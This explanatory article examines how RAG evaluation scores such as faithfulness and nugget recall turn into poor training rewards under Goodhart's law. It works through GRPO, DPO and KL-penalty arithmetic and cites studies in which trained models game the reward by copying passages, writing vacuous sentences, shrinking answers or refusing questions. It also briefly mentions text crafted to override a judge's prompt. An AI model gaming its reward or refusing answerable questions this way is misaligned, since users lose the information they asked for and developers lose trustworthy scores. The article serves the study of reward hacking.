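# Why automated evaluation metrics make poor reward signals: Goodhart's law and the scoring of retrieval-augmented answers

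## What are faithfulness and relevance scores, and how does a score become a reward?

An automated evaluation metric is a procedure that software uses to grade a language model's output, so that developers can compare systems without paying people to read every answer. Developers now also use many of these metrics in training, where the grade becomes a reward, a number that the training procedure pushes the model to increase. A metric may sort good answers from bad ones quite well in a fixed collection but stop doing so once a model is trained to score highly on it. Such a failure is an example of Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

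Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is convenient for studying the problem because its answers come with the evidence they are meant to be based on, and developers have several scores for comparing the two.

### Why developers grade RAG answers automatically

A RAG system answers a question with a language model that also receives passages from a search step. *Can LLMs Be Trusted for Evaluating RAG Systems?* (Brehme, Ströhle and Breu, 2025), a survey of 63 papers, divides these systems into three components. Indexing organises a document collection for search, usually as short passages. Retrieval finds the passages that best match a question. Generation puts those passages into the model's prompt beside the question and produces the answer. The passages make up for two weaknesses that *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) describes: a model working from memory has no information about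 events after its training, and it retains rarely mentioned facts poorly.

Each component has settings, such as the choice of search model or the wording of the prompt, and changing any of them can alter the answers. Developers therefore need to grade the same system repeatedly, which is slow when people do it. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 test of RAG systems at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of shared tests organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Participants received 105 questions, but NIST's assessors had time to judge the retrieved documents for only 22 of them, and for only three submissions from each group.

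### How the scores work

Ragas, the framework that Es and colleagues built, needs no reference answer written by a person. Its faithfulness score takes two steps. A language model breaks the answer into short statements, each making one assertion. The model then returns yes or no for each statement, according to whether the retrieved passages support it. A model that does this second job is a checker. The score is a simple ratio:

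faithfulness = supported statements / all statements

An answer can be faithful to an incorrect passage, as the survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) points out, so a high faithfulness score does not mean the answer is true. *RAG-Zeval* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines correctness with the same ratio as faithfulness, except that the checker compares each claim with a known right answer instead of the retrieved passages.

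Answer relevance measures how directly an answer addresses the question. Ragas computes it backwards. A language model reads the answer and writes n questions that it could be answering, q₁ to qₙ. An embedding model turns each of these, and the user's real question q, into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text. The score is the average cosine similarity between the real question and the generated ones, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction:

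answer relevance = (1/n) × [sim(q, q₁) + … + sim(q, qₙ)]

The idea behind the relevance score is that a reader can guess the question from a direct and complete answer. Es and colleagues state that the score does not account for factual accuracy, and the two can differ widely. Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026) put 300 questions about AI policy to several systems in *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*. A small model answering from memory scored 0.733 for relevance and 0.581 for accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.744 for relevance and 0.777 for accuracy, so the two differed by 0.196 in accuracy but only 0.011 in relevance.

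Other scores grade the search step. The original Ragas paper has one, context relevance, which is the share of sentences in the retrieved passages that a language model picks out as needed for the answer. The project later added context precision and context recall. Ragas' *Context Precision*, a page of the project's documentation, defines a score that depends on the order of the passages:

context precision = Σₖ (precision@k × vₖ) / number of relevant passages

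Here precision@k is the share of relevant passages among the top k, and vₖ is 1 if the passage at rank k is relevant and 0 otherwise. Context recall is the share of claims in a reference answer that the retrieved passages support. Any such ratio is only as accurate as the checker that judges relevance or support. In the example in Ragas' *Context Recall*, the reference is "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris" and the only passage is "Paris is the capital of France". The printed score is 1.0, although the passage doesn't mention the tower.

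Nugget recall starts from what a good answer ought to contain. A nugget is a key fact, sometimes written as a question with its answer. The method goes back to TREC's question-answering test of 2003, and Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, adapted it to RAG. Assessors, or a language model, list the nuggets for a question and mark each as vital (a good answer must have it) or okay (worth having but not essential). Writing such a list by hand took NIST's assessors about two and a half hours per question. The main score counts only vital nuggets that the answer contains in full:

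strict vital recall = vital nuggets fully present / all vital nuggets

TREC kept this score for 2025 and separately graded the citations in each sentence, giving 1 point if the cited document fully supported the sentence, 0.5 if it partly supported it and 0 if it did not support it. Upadhyay and colleagues give the example of a three-sentence answer with one fully supported sentence, one partly supported sentence and one sentence without a citation. Dividing the 1.5 points by the two citations gives a weighted precision of 0.75, and dividing them by the three sentences gives a weighted recall of 0.5. Only recall counts the uncited sentence, so a reward based on precision alone would not penalize uncited sentences.

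Es and colleagues tested how well such scores match human opinion by having two annotators compare pairs of answers, or pairs of contexts, for questions about 50 recent Wikipedia pages. Ragas scores matched the annotators' choices in 95% of cases for faithfulness, 78% for answer relevance and 70% for context relevance. Asking ChatGPT for a score out of ten did worse, at 72%, 52% and 63%. However, the faithfulness test was easy because it compared an answer written with the Wikipedia text to one written without it.

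### One answer scored by hand

Suppose a user asks when the Golden Gate Bridge opened and how long its main span is. The search step returns two passages. The top-ranked one is about a different bridge: "The San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge opened in November 1936." The other contains a misprint: "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in May 1937. Its main span is 1,820 metres long. Joseph Strauss was its chief engineer." The span is actually 1,280 metres long. The system's answer makes four claims.

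| Claim in the answer | Do the passages support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1937 | Yes | Yes |
| Its main span is 1,820 metres long | Yes | No |
| Joseph Strauss was its chief engineer | Yes | Yes |
| Its colour is International Orange | No | Yes |

Faithfulness is 3/4, or 0.75. Three of the four claims are also true, but they are not the same three that the retrieved text supports. If the model had ignored the misprint and given 1,280 metres, all four claims would have been true, but faithfulness would have dropped to 0.5.

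Suppose the reference answer is "The bridge opened in 1937 and its main span is 1,280 metres long." Correctness, as Li and colleagues define it, is 1/4, because the reference doesn't mention the engineer or the paint. Context recall is 1/2, since the passages support the year and contradict the length. Context precision is 0.5, because the top-ranked passage is irrelevant and precision at rank 2 is 1/2. Swapping the two passages would raise context precision to 1. Context relevance is 2/4, because two of the four retrieved sentences are relevant to the question. If the year and the length are the two vital nuggets, strict vital recall is 1/2.

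Calculating answer relevance requires an embedding model, so the similarities here are invented for illustration. Suppose the three generated questions are about the opening date and span (similarity 0.96), the chief engineer (0.74) and the colour (0.70), which gives an average of 0.80. Cutting the engineer and the colour from the answer would raise the score to about 0.96. Correcting the length would probably not change the score, because none of the generated questions includes the figure.

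### From score to reward

In training, a language model is a policy, meaning a probability distribution over the possible answers to each question. People want answers that are true, complete and useful, but nobody has a formula for that, so training instead maximises a computable score called the proxy reward.

A developer can optimise a proxy reward without changing the model. In best-of-n sampling, the system draws n answers to a question, scores each and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose one answer in ten has a feature, whether accuracy or a quirk of the checker, that puts its score above the rest. A single answer has that feature 10% of the time, but the best of 16 has it about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶).

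Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics, changes the policy itself. The policy produces a group of answers to one question, and each answer i receives a reward rᵢ. Its advantage is its distance from the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the reward is faithfulness and the policy produces four short answers to the question about the bridge.

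| Sampled answer | Faithfulness | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1937, and its main span is 1,820 metres long | 1.0 | +1 |
| It opened in 1937, and its main span is 1,280 metres long | 0.5 | −1 |
| It opened in May 1937 | 1.0 | +1 |
| It opened in 1937, and its colour is International Orange | 0.5 | −1 |

The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.25. The only complete and correct answer in the group becomes less likely, and the one that repeats the misprint becomes more likely.

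Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the advantages larger when the rewards in a group vary little, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. If the four scores had been 0.76, 0.74, 0.76 and 0.74, the advantages would still have been +1 and −1, so a trivial difference between two checker verdicts can count as much as a substantial one.

GRPO also depends on ranking answers to the same question, which is where a metric tends to be weakest. Pradeep and colleagues measured how similarly automatic and human nugget scores rank systems, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. When scores were averaged across questions, τ was 0.887. When τ was calculated separately for each question, it averaged 0.490. Leaving ties aside, the automatic score ordered about 94% of pairs of systems as the assessors did, but only about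 75% of pairs of answers to the same question. The researchers concluded that the method was good enough to compare systems but inadequate for diagnosing individual answers.

Trainers usually add a brake. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained policy π has moved from the starting model π₀:

KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(y) × log[π(y) / π₀(y)], summed over all answers y

If the starting model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and the trained policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. The KL penalty is this divergence times a coefficient β, and training maximises the average reward minus the penalty. GRPO puts the penalty directly into its training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. Li and colleagues used GRPO with eight samples at a time and a β of 0.015, though they were training a checker rather than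 a model that answers questions.

What β does is easiest to see from the policy that would be optimal under this objective, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives as

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take two answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.5. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring one by e, about 2.7. With β at 0.05 it multiplies them by e¹⁰, about 22,000. The penalty puts a price on every departure from the starting model, good or bad, and how much protection that buys is an empirical matter.

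Direct preference optimization (DPO), from the 2023 paper of the same name, uses the same formula in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives r(y) = β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] plus a term that depends only on the question. That term cancels when two answers to one question are compared, so training needs no explicit reward, only pairs of a chosen answer c and a rejected answer d. With σ for the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, the loss for a pair is

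−log σ( β log[π(c)/π₀(c)] − β log[π(d)/π₀(d)] )

Training lowers this loss by raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. The result therefore depends on who or what chooses the answers. Mathur and colleagues had people pick the better of two responses, using pairs built from 2,000 policy questions. Faithfulness rose from 0.78 to 0.80, while accuracy barely changed, from 0.605 to 0.601. If the pairs are instead labelled by faithfulness score, the answer with the misprint beats the correct one, and the proxy reward enters training through the labels. The 2023 paper left open how reward over-optimisation would appear in this setting.

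### Tuning by hand is optimisation too

None of this requires a training run. A developer who tries ten prompts and ships the one with the highest faithfulness score has done best-of-ten sampling over systems. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when developers design a system around its evaluation. They built Crucible, a RAG system that writes its own list of nuggets and assembles a report to cover them. A companion paper, *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), presents this design as sound engineering, and it may well be. On a test that scores nuggets and citations, Crucible beat GINGER, a similar system designed for a different evaluation, by 16% to 100%, depending on the measure.

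The group then had Crucible discard any sentence that failed the evaluator's own citation check. Citation support, measured by that same check, rose by 18 to 20%. In a later TREC test with automatic grading, the filter raised citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and all the filtered variants scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In a separate TREC test where people graded the citations, the group's methods scored between 0.59 and 0.80. The tasks differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the group takes the contrast as a sign that filtering had inflated the automatic scores. They still think the filter is worth keeping. When they compared two reports by eye, one team member found the citations in the filtered report more faithful. A higher score could therefore reflect better citations or exploitation of the check, and Dietz and colleagues stress that such inflation can occur without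 anyone intending to cheat.

### Where Goodhart's law comes from

Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 article on monetary policy in the United Kingdom by the British economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote that a regularity in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." Goodhart was writing about the money supply. A central bank may see that some measure of money has moved in step with spending and decide to control spending through it. Banks and borrowers then find other ways to lend and pay, and the relationship breaks down.

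The familiar wording came more than twenty years later. In 1996 Keith Hoskin, writing about the history of accountability, gave the name "Goodhart's law" to the claim that every measure that becomes a target becomes a bad measure. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern restated the claim the next year in a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She gave the example of examinations, arguing that the more a good result is expected, the less it distinguishes between candidates. Citation scores that all lie between 0.97 and 0.99 have the same problem.

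The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar conclusion about social statistics, in versions dating back to 1969. Campbell's law holds that the more decision-makers rely on a quantitative indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. In 1976, he too wrote about tests. He thought achievement tests may be good indicators of what pupils know as long as teachers aim at general competence, but that once the scores become the goal of teaching, they lose that value and the teaching suffers.

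## Why can a score that agrees with human judgement mislead once it is optimised?

Developers usually justify a metric by showing that it agrees with people. They collect answers from existing systems, have annotators grade them, and compare those grades with the metric's. This measures agreement only on those answers. Training changes the answers the model writes, and the agreement may not carry over to the new ones.

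### What a validation study measures

*ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a version of the Ragas scores with the judgements of two annotators, using 90 questions about an anatomy textbook, a policy brief and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. For faithfulness, the checker's verdict on a statement matched the annotators' verdicts 90 to 93% of the time. But the passages supported nearly every statement, so a checker that always answered yes would have done about as well.

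Cohen's kappa corrects for this by discounting agreement expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Here it ranged from −0.01 to 0.30. Rehman and colleagues attribute the low values to the scarcity of unsupported statements, and another coefficient, which is less sensitive to scarcity, stayed around 0.9. But the two annotators reached a kappa of 0.60 to 0.75 with each other on the same statements, so scarcity can't be the whole explanation. The checker and the annotators seldom identified the same statements as unsupported. Those statements matter most for a reward, because if every answer in a GRPO group scores 1, there is nothing to reinforce, and scores differ only when the checker marks statements as unsupported.

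The poor answers in a validation study also tend to be poor in ordinary ways. To test answer relevance, Es and colleagues asked ChatGPT for incomplete answers. Larger studies have a similar limit. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with human assessors on citations from 45 submissions across 36 topics. GPT-4o and the assessors gave the same grade 56% of the time when the assessors worked from scratch, and 72% when the assessors edited existing grades. A second person who rejudged disputed cases sided with GPT-4o more often than with the first assessor, so GPT-4o may be a better checker than the raw figures suggest. Still, these results only describe its accuracy on answers written by the systems of 2024.

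A high correlation can also come from the choice of systems. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) notes that including many systems of very different quality raises the correlation, even if the judge cannot tell the best ones apart. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) catalogues such problems, and *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) acknowledges one of them in its own evaluation, the "Old System Trope", because it tested its judge on search systems from before 2024, whereas newer systems are likely to contain language models. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) predicts that today's strong correlations will weaken as developers build judges into the systems being judged.

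*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy reward as one that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, such as the model before training. Under this definition, a proxy can be arbitrarily wrong about behaviour that the base policy never shows. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns a lower true reward than the base policy did. In one of the paper's five test settings, a simulation of motorway traffic, the proxy was average speed, which correlates with shorter journeys when people drive normally. The trained policy made self-driving cars block the on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely.

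In another setting, a language model was optimised against the score of a small reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer. A larger reward model stood in for true quality. Optimising the small model's score without any constraint lowered the larger model's score from 16.37 to 9.16.

### Normal errors shrink the gains

How far optimisation goes wrong depends on how the metric's errors are distributed. Write the score as M = G + ξ, where G is an answer's true quality and ξ is the error. Suppose that both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, that they are independent, and that score and quality have a correlation of 0.8. If quality has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 1/0.8² − 1, or 0.5625. For an answer that scores m above average, the expected quality above average is

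E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / [Var(G) + Var(ξ)] = m × 1/1.5625 = 0.64m

The factor 0.64 is the square of the correlation. An answer that scores 25 points above average can be expected to be 16 points better than average, with the other 9 points due to luck. The table applies this factor to best-of-n sampling, for answers whose quality has a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Answers sampled | Winner's score above average | Winner's expected quality above average |
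|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 | 14 |
| 100 | 31 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 41 | 26 |

The score overstates the gain by more and more, but quality keeps rising. Meanwhile, the correlation falls from 0.8 over all answers to about 0.48 among the top tenth by score and about 0.38 among the top hundredth. A developer who looked only at the top answers might conclude that the metric had failed, although it still selects good ones.

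Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this case benign in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, and they also drop the assumption of independence. If a and b are the variances of quality and error, and c is their covariance, the factor for very high scores becomes (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). It stays positive as long as quality varies more than the error does, so if everything is normal, optimisation will not backfire under that condition even when the error depends on quality.

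### Large errors can reverse them

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a blog post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law, points out that in a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of the values at least 4 standard deviations above the average reach 5. A very high score is therefore more likely to combine fairly high quality with a fairly large error than to come from an extreme value of either.

When errors follow a heavy-tailed distribution, their probability falls slowly as they get larger. For example, under a power law in which the chance of an error larger than x is proportional to x^−2.5, about 57% of the errors above 4 are also above 5. A very high score then most likely comes from a single huge error on an answer of ordinary quality.

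*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses this contrast to separate two forms of the law. In the weak form, optimising past some point raises the score but not quality. In the strong form, it lowers quality, because score and quality are negatively correlated among the top-scoring answers. In the paper's examples, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponentially distributed errors, where large errors are more common than under a normal distribution but less common than under a power law, quality rises and then levels off. With power-law errors, it rises, then falls back to the average of the unselected answers.

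The fall occurs even though the errors are independent of quality. Suppose the system keeps only answers that score at least 3. An answer of quality 1 then needs an error of at least 2, and an answer of quality 0 needs at least 3. Under the power law above, errors that exceed some value average 1.67 times that value. The good answers that pass therefore have an average error of 3.33 and an average score of 4.33, while the worthless ones have an average error and score of 5. Worthless answers are less likely to pass, but those that pass do so by a wider margin on average, so raising the threshold removes a smaller share of them than of the good answers.

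El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule for such errors is that keeping a smaller share of answers than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between the metric and human judgement. With a correlation of 0.9, that means keeping about half of the answers. Keeping only the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. They derived the rule for small errors, so it serves more as a warning than as an exact cutoff. But best-of-100 sampling is about as selective as keeping the top 1%, and metrics agree with people far less closely than the rule would require for that.

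The blog post shows that if the error is independent of quality, selecting for a high score can never do worse on average than choosing at random. Without independence, there is no such guarantee. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, but has a heavier tail for worse answers. Optimising the score then makes quality worse without limit. A validation study that reported only the metric's bias and typical error would miss this problem.

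In a toy simulation by the same researchers, the correlation was again 0.8. An algorithm recommended content to a user whose taste drifted towards whatever they had already seen, and the measure of satisfaction underestimated this drift. Among 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the one with the highest measured satisfaction scored 61,099 on that measure but only 986 on true satisfaction. The highest true satisfaction of any setting was 56,539.

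It is less clear whether real reward signals have heavy-tailed errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examined two open reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, which suggests light tails. However, Kwa and colleagues think that in practice the errors probably depend on quality. A commenter on the blog post raised a stronger objection to treating error as independent noise. The commenter argued that people worry about proxies because a proxy that works in familiar situations may have nothing to do with the goal in unfamiliar ones.

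### Ten bad answers in a thousand

Faithfulness scores lie between 0 and 1, so no error can exceed 1, but the metric can still fail in a similar way if the worst answers get the highest scores. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate answers, with quality also measured from 0 to 1. For 990 of them, the score equals the quality, which is 0.4 for 330 answers, 0.6 for another 330 and 0.8 for the remaining 330. The other ten have a quality of 0 but score 1.0 because they trigger a fault in the checker.

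Mean quality is 0.594, the mean score is 0.604, and the product of the two averages 0.3828 per answer. That gives

covariance = 0.3828 − 0.594 × 0.604 = 0.0240

correlation = 0.0240 / √(0.0300 × 0.0280) = 0.83

The correlation is slightly higher than in the normal example, yet the ten top-scored answers have a mean quality of zero.

| Answers kept, by score | Mean quality |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0.59 |
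| Top 340 | 0.78 |
| Top 100 | 0.72 |
| Top 20 | 0.40 |
| Top 10 | 0.00 |

Mild selection on the metric improves the result, but strong selection ruins it. Validation could easily miss this problem, because a random sample of 50 answers has about a 60% chance of containing none of the ten that the metric misjudges. In such a sample, the metric would agree perfectly with people.

Training can do more damage than selection because it changes how common the bad answers are. Suppose a model starts by writing these 1,000 answers equally often. Under the optimal policy formula given earlier, with β at 0.05, the ten bad answers go from 1% of the model's output to 62%, and mean quality falls from 0.59 to 0.30.

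Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the turning point in advance without a mathematical description of the gap between proxy and goal. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on optimisation as a matter of principle. A more modest option for a RAG score is to keep measuring true quality during training. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, computes the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window of recent answers and treats a drift towards zero or below as a warning. In the normal case, this correlation can fall while answers are still improving, so the average quality needs watching as well.

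### Four variants of the law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides these failures into four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. It builds on Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

Regressional Goodhart is the normal case, in which selecting for a high score also selects for a high error. If a checker misreads one statement in twenty at random, the answer it scores highest out of 16 probably leads partly because of misreadings in its favour. *Goodhart Taxonomy* calls this the most benign variant and also the hardest to avoid, since it appears whenever score and quality are not identical. The top-scored answer is still the best choice. A second checker with independent errors can show how good it is, and a developer who knows how the errors are distributed can correct for them with Bayes' rule, as *Embedded Agency*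 (2019) suggests. The factor of 0.64 is such a correction.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation selects answers unlike those on which the metric was seen to agree with human judgement. Sometimes the metric rests on a simplification that holds only over the usual range, just as a short stretch of a curve can look straight. In other cases the relationship itself changes beyond some point, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for.

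Refusals are one example in RAG. An ordinary answer with fewer unsupported statements is usually better. "I don't know" contains no statements at all, so faithfulness becomes zero divided by zero, and the reward is whatever the developer's code returns in that case. If it returns 1, a model can get the maximum reward by refusing every question. Rehman and colleagues left out questions that their documents could not answer, because the Ragas metrics are not designed to score refusals. Their agreement figures therefore could not reveal this problem. Copying passages word for word, which the next section covers, is another extreme.

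Causal Goodhart arises when someone tries to improve quality by raising a score that correlates with it but does not cause it. Suppose answers with more citations tend to be better because a thorough search produces both the citations and the quality. A developer who tells the model to cite at least five documents will get more citations, but the search will be no more thorough. *Goodhart Taxonomy* identifies this variant by the fact that it disappears if one only selects from sampled answers. If the model wrote 16 answers without the instruction, the one with the most citations would still tend to come from a thorough search.

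Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. A company that wants RAG systems to recommend its product could fill its web pages with short, self-contained claims that a checker can easily match to an answer. A system rewarded for citation support would then tend to cite those pages. Some attacks target the judge directly. Dietz and colleagues mention research in which text contains instructions meant to override the judge's prompt.

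Manheim and Garrabrant also include the cobra effect, in which offering a reward gives people an interest opposed to that of whoever offers it. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras for the money. A team that designs its RAG system around a known evaluator to climb a leaderboard is responding to the same kind of incentive.

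### Where the variants overlap

One failure can fit several of these descriptions. The failure is regressional if the checker overrated the ten bad answers by chance, and extremal if they share a feature that the checker always misjudges. If a publisher discovers that feature and fills web pages with it, the failure is also adversarial. According to *Goodhart Taxonomy*, extremal and adversarial failures are likely to occur together, because an adversary can manipulate a few extreme cases more easily than all the ordinary ones.

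Causal and regressional failures can look the same in data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of length. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model learns to favour length, and optimisation then produces longer answers that are no better. According to the paper, a graph of score against quality should look much as it would with random error. Telling them apart requires an experiment, such as padding an answer without adding information and checking whether its score rises.

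The variants differ in how much searching they require. Regressional failure needs only one choice from a fixed list. Extremal failure can also happen with a fixed list, but only if the list already contains an extreme answer that the metric overrates. A person rewriting a prompt is enough for causal failure. Only the adversarial variant requires an agent that gains from the metric's errors and acts on them.

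A policy trained with GRPO can show features of several of the four variants of Goodhart's law. Training amounts to a search for the checker's errors, even though the policy needs no goal of its own. When the checker overrates a sampled answer, the update makes similar answers more likely, and the next round of sampling tries variations on them. Errors unrelated to any feature of the answer mostly average out over many samples, but a consistent error gives the same undeserved reward every time. Training can therefore reach extreme answers that were in no validation set, and it can increase a feature such as length directly, as in the causal variant. The 2022 paper says its experiments were unlikely to capture adversarial effects, because its models could not deliberately manipulate the reward model. It warns that its scaling laws might break down for models that can.

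## What does a model learn when it is rewarded for supported sentences?

The simplest way to turn faithfulness into a reward is to score each answer by the share of its sentences that the retrieved passages support. A model can raise that share by writing more reliable sentences, which is what developers want, but also by copying sentences from the passages, leaving out anything risky, or writing sentences too empty to be wrong. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained open models on this reward and tracked each of these changes separately. Without safeguards, the reward came close to its maximum while the answers became much less useful.

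### An older finding from summarisation

Summarization researchers had already found that copying raises faithfulness. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of copying alone. They sorted training examples into four groups by how many of a summary's words came from the article, and trained one model on each group without any technique for improving faithfulness. On Gigaword, a collection of news articles and headlines, the model trained on the group with the least copying took 50% of its words from the article, and annotators judged its headlines faithful 72% of the time. The model trained on the group with the most copying took 87% of its words from the article, and its headlines were judged faithful 89% of the time. Two published methods for improving faithfulness did not consistently beat models that copied as much, so most of their apparent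 gains came from copying.

This trade-off can be avoided. For each article, Ladhak and colleagues also took the four models' headlines and used human judgements to pick a faithful one that copied as little as possible. Of the chosen headlines, 98% were faithful, and 64% of their words came from the article. For an ordinary model trained on all the data, the figures were 83% and 76%.

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained an 11-billion-parameter model to write one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. The reward was a faithfulness score from an entailment model, which estimates the probability that one text follows from another, and training included a KL penalty. The share of summaries that the entailment model accepted rose from 64% to 95%. Human raters were stricter, but the share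 they found fully supported also rose, from 27% to 57%. They judged more of the summaries concise, and more of them focused on the important points.

Some of the gain still came from saying less. The summaries became about a fifth shorter. Roit and colleagues inspected 60 summaries from a run with a stronger KL penalty. The verdict on each had changed during training, and 27 had lost a detail, such as the reason for an arrest. The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, raised its score by halving the length of its summaries.

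The large summariser had many real errors to correct, which may be why the reward helped it so much. Current models often start much closer to the maximum score. Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters that Pham and colleagues studied, scored 87 out of 100 before it was trained on the reward.

### Why copying raises the reward

Pham and colleagues count a sentence as supported if their checker puts the probability of support at 50% or more. They call a sentence copied if at least half of its words lie in stretches of five or more words that also occur in the passages, and authored otherwise.

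Suppose an answer has n sentences, of which n_c are copied and n_a are authored. Let s_c be the share of copied sentences that the passages support, and s_a the same share for authored sentences. The number of supported sentences is then n_c × s_c + n_a × s_a. Dividing by n, and writing ρ for the copied share n_c/n, gives the reward:

R = ρ × s_c + (1 − ρ) × s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

With s_a and s_c fixed, the reward is linear in ρ and increases with ρ whenever copied sentences are supported more often than authored ones.

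Human labels give an idea of the slope. RAGTruth is a collection of RAG answers in which people marked every unsupported stretch of text. Across 131,087 sentences, 12.2% of the authored ones and 1.9% of the copied ones contained an error. So s_a is 0.878, s_c is 0.981, and the slope is 0.103:

ρ = 0.4: R = 0.878 + 0.4 × 0.103 = 0.919

ρ = 0.8: R = 0.878 + 0.8 × 0.103 = 0.960

Doubling the copied share cuts the unsupported share from 8.1% to 4.0%, although the model's own sentences are as unreliable as before. As the first section showed, GRPO can give a small difference like this one (0.04) as much weight as a large one.

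These error rates come from human judgments, so a more accurate checker would not remove the incentive to copy. Copied sentences really are better supported, but they can't be used to judge how well the model handles evidence when it has to write in its own words.

The incentive to copy is stronger where the passages contain no ready-made answer. On ELI5, a set of open-ended questions from a Reddit forum, the checker rejected 23.9% of Qwen3.5-9B's authored sentences and 3.0% of its copied ones, which doubles the slope to 0.209. The effect does not depend on training. When Pham and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward, the copied share rose for every model and question set they tried.

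### What training did to the answers

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 3,689 questions, sampling eight answers to each. The table shows results on test questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers. Copied words are those in verbatim stretches of five or more words. A vacuous sentence is one that the checker accepts even when given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The table gives these as a share of supported authored sentences. Exact match is the share of known short answers that appear in the response.

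| Training | Reward | Copied words (%) | Length (words) | Vacuous sentences (%) | Refusals (%) | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO, KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4 | 56 | 16.9 | 1.7 | 41.8 |
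| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4 | 44.9 | 60 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 43.8 |

Under plain GRPO, with no penalty, the reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9, while copying nearly doubled and answers shrank from 74 words to 14. By the end, 81% of the answers contained no sentence the model had written itself. Exact match fell from 45.5 to 27.6, so the answers had lost much of the information people were asking for.

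Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, reached a reward of 99.8 in another way, by writing generic answers of about eight words. Its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its exact match score was 0.5. Copying fell from 45.5% to 4.6%, so a developer who monitored only copying might have thought the run had succeeded.

### How each defence moved the problem

The KL penalty held copying at its original level, but answers became shorter and less informative, and refusals more than doubled. Pham and colleagues used a single penalty strength, GRPO's default of 0.04. They argue that a larger value would shrink the reward gain along with the shortcut, but report no runs that test this.

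A more direct defence is to subtract a penalty for copying from the reward. The penalty equalled the gap in support between copied and authored sentences, measured on the training questions, so that on average a copied sentence would earn no more than an authored one. Copying fell to 11.8%, and the model then declined to answer 64.5% of the questions.

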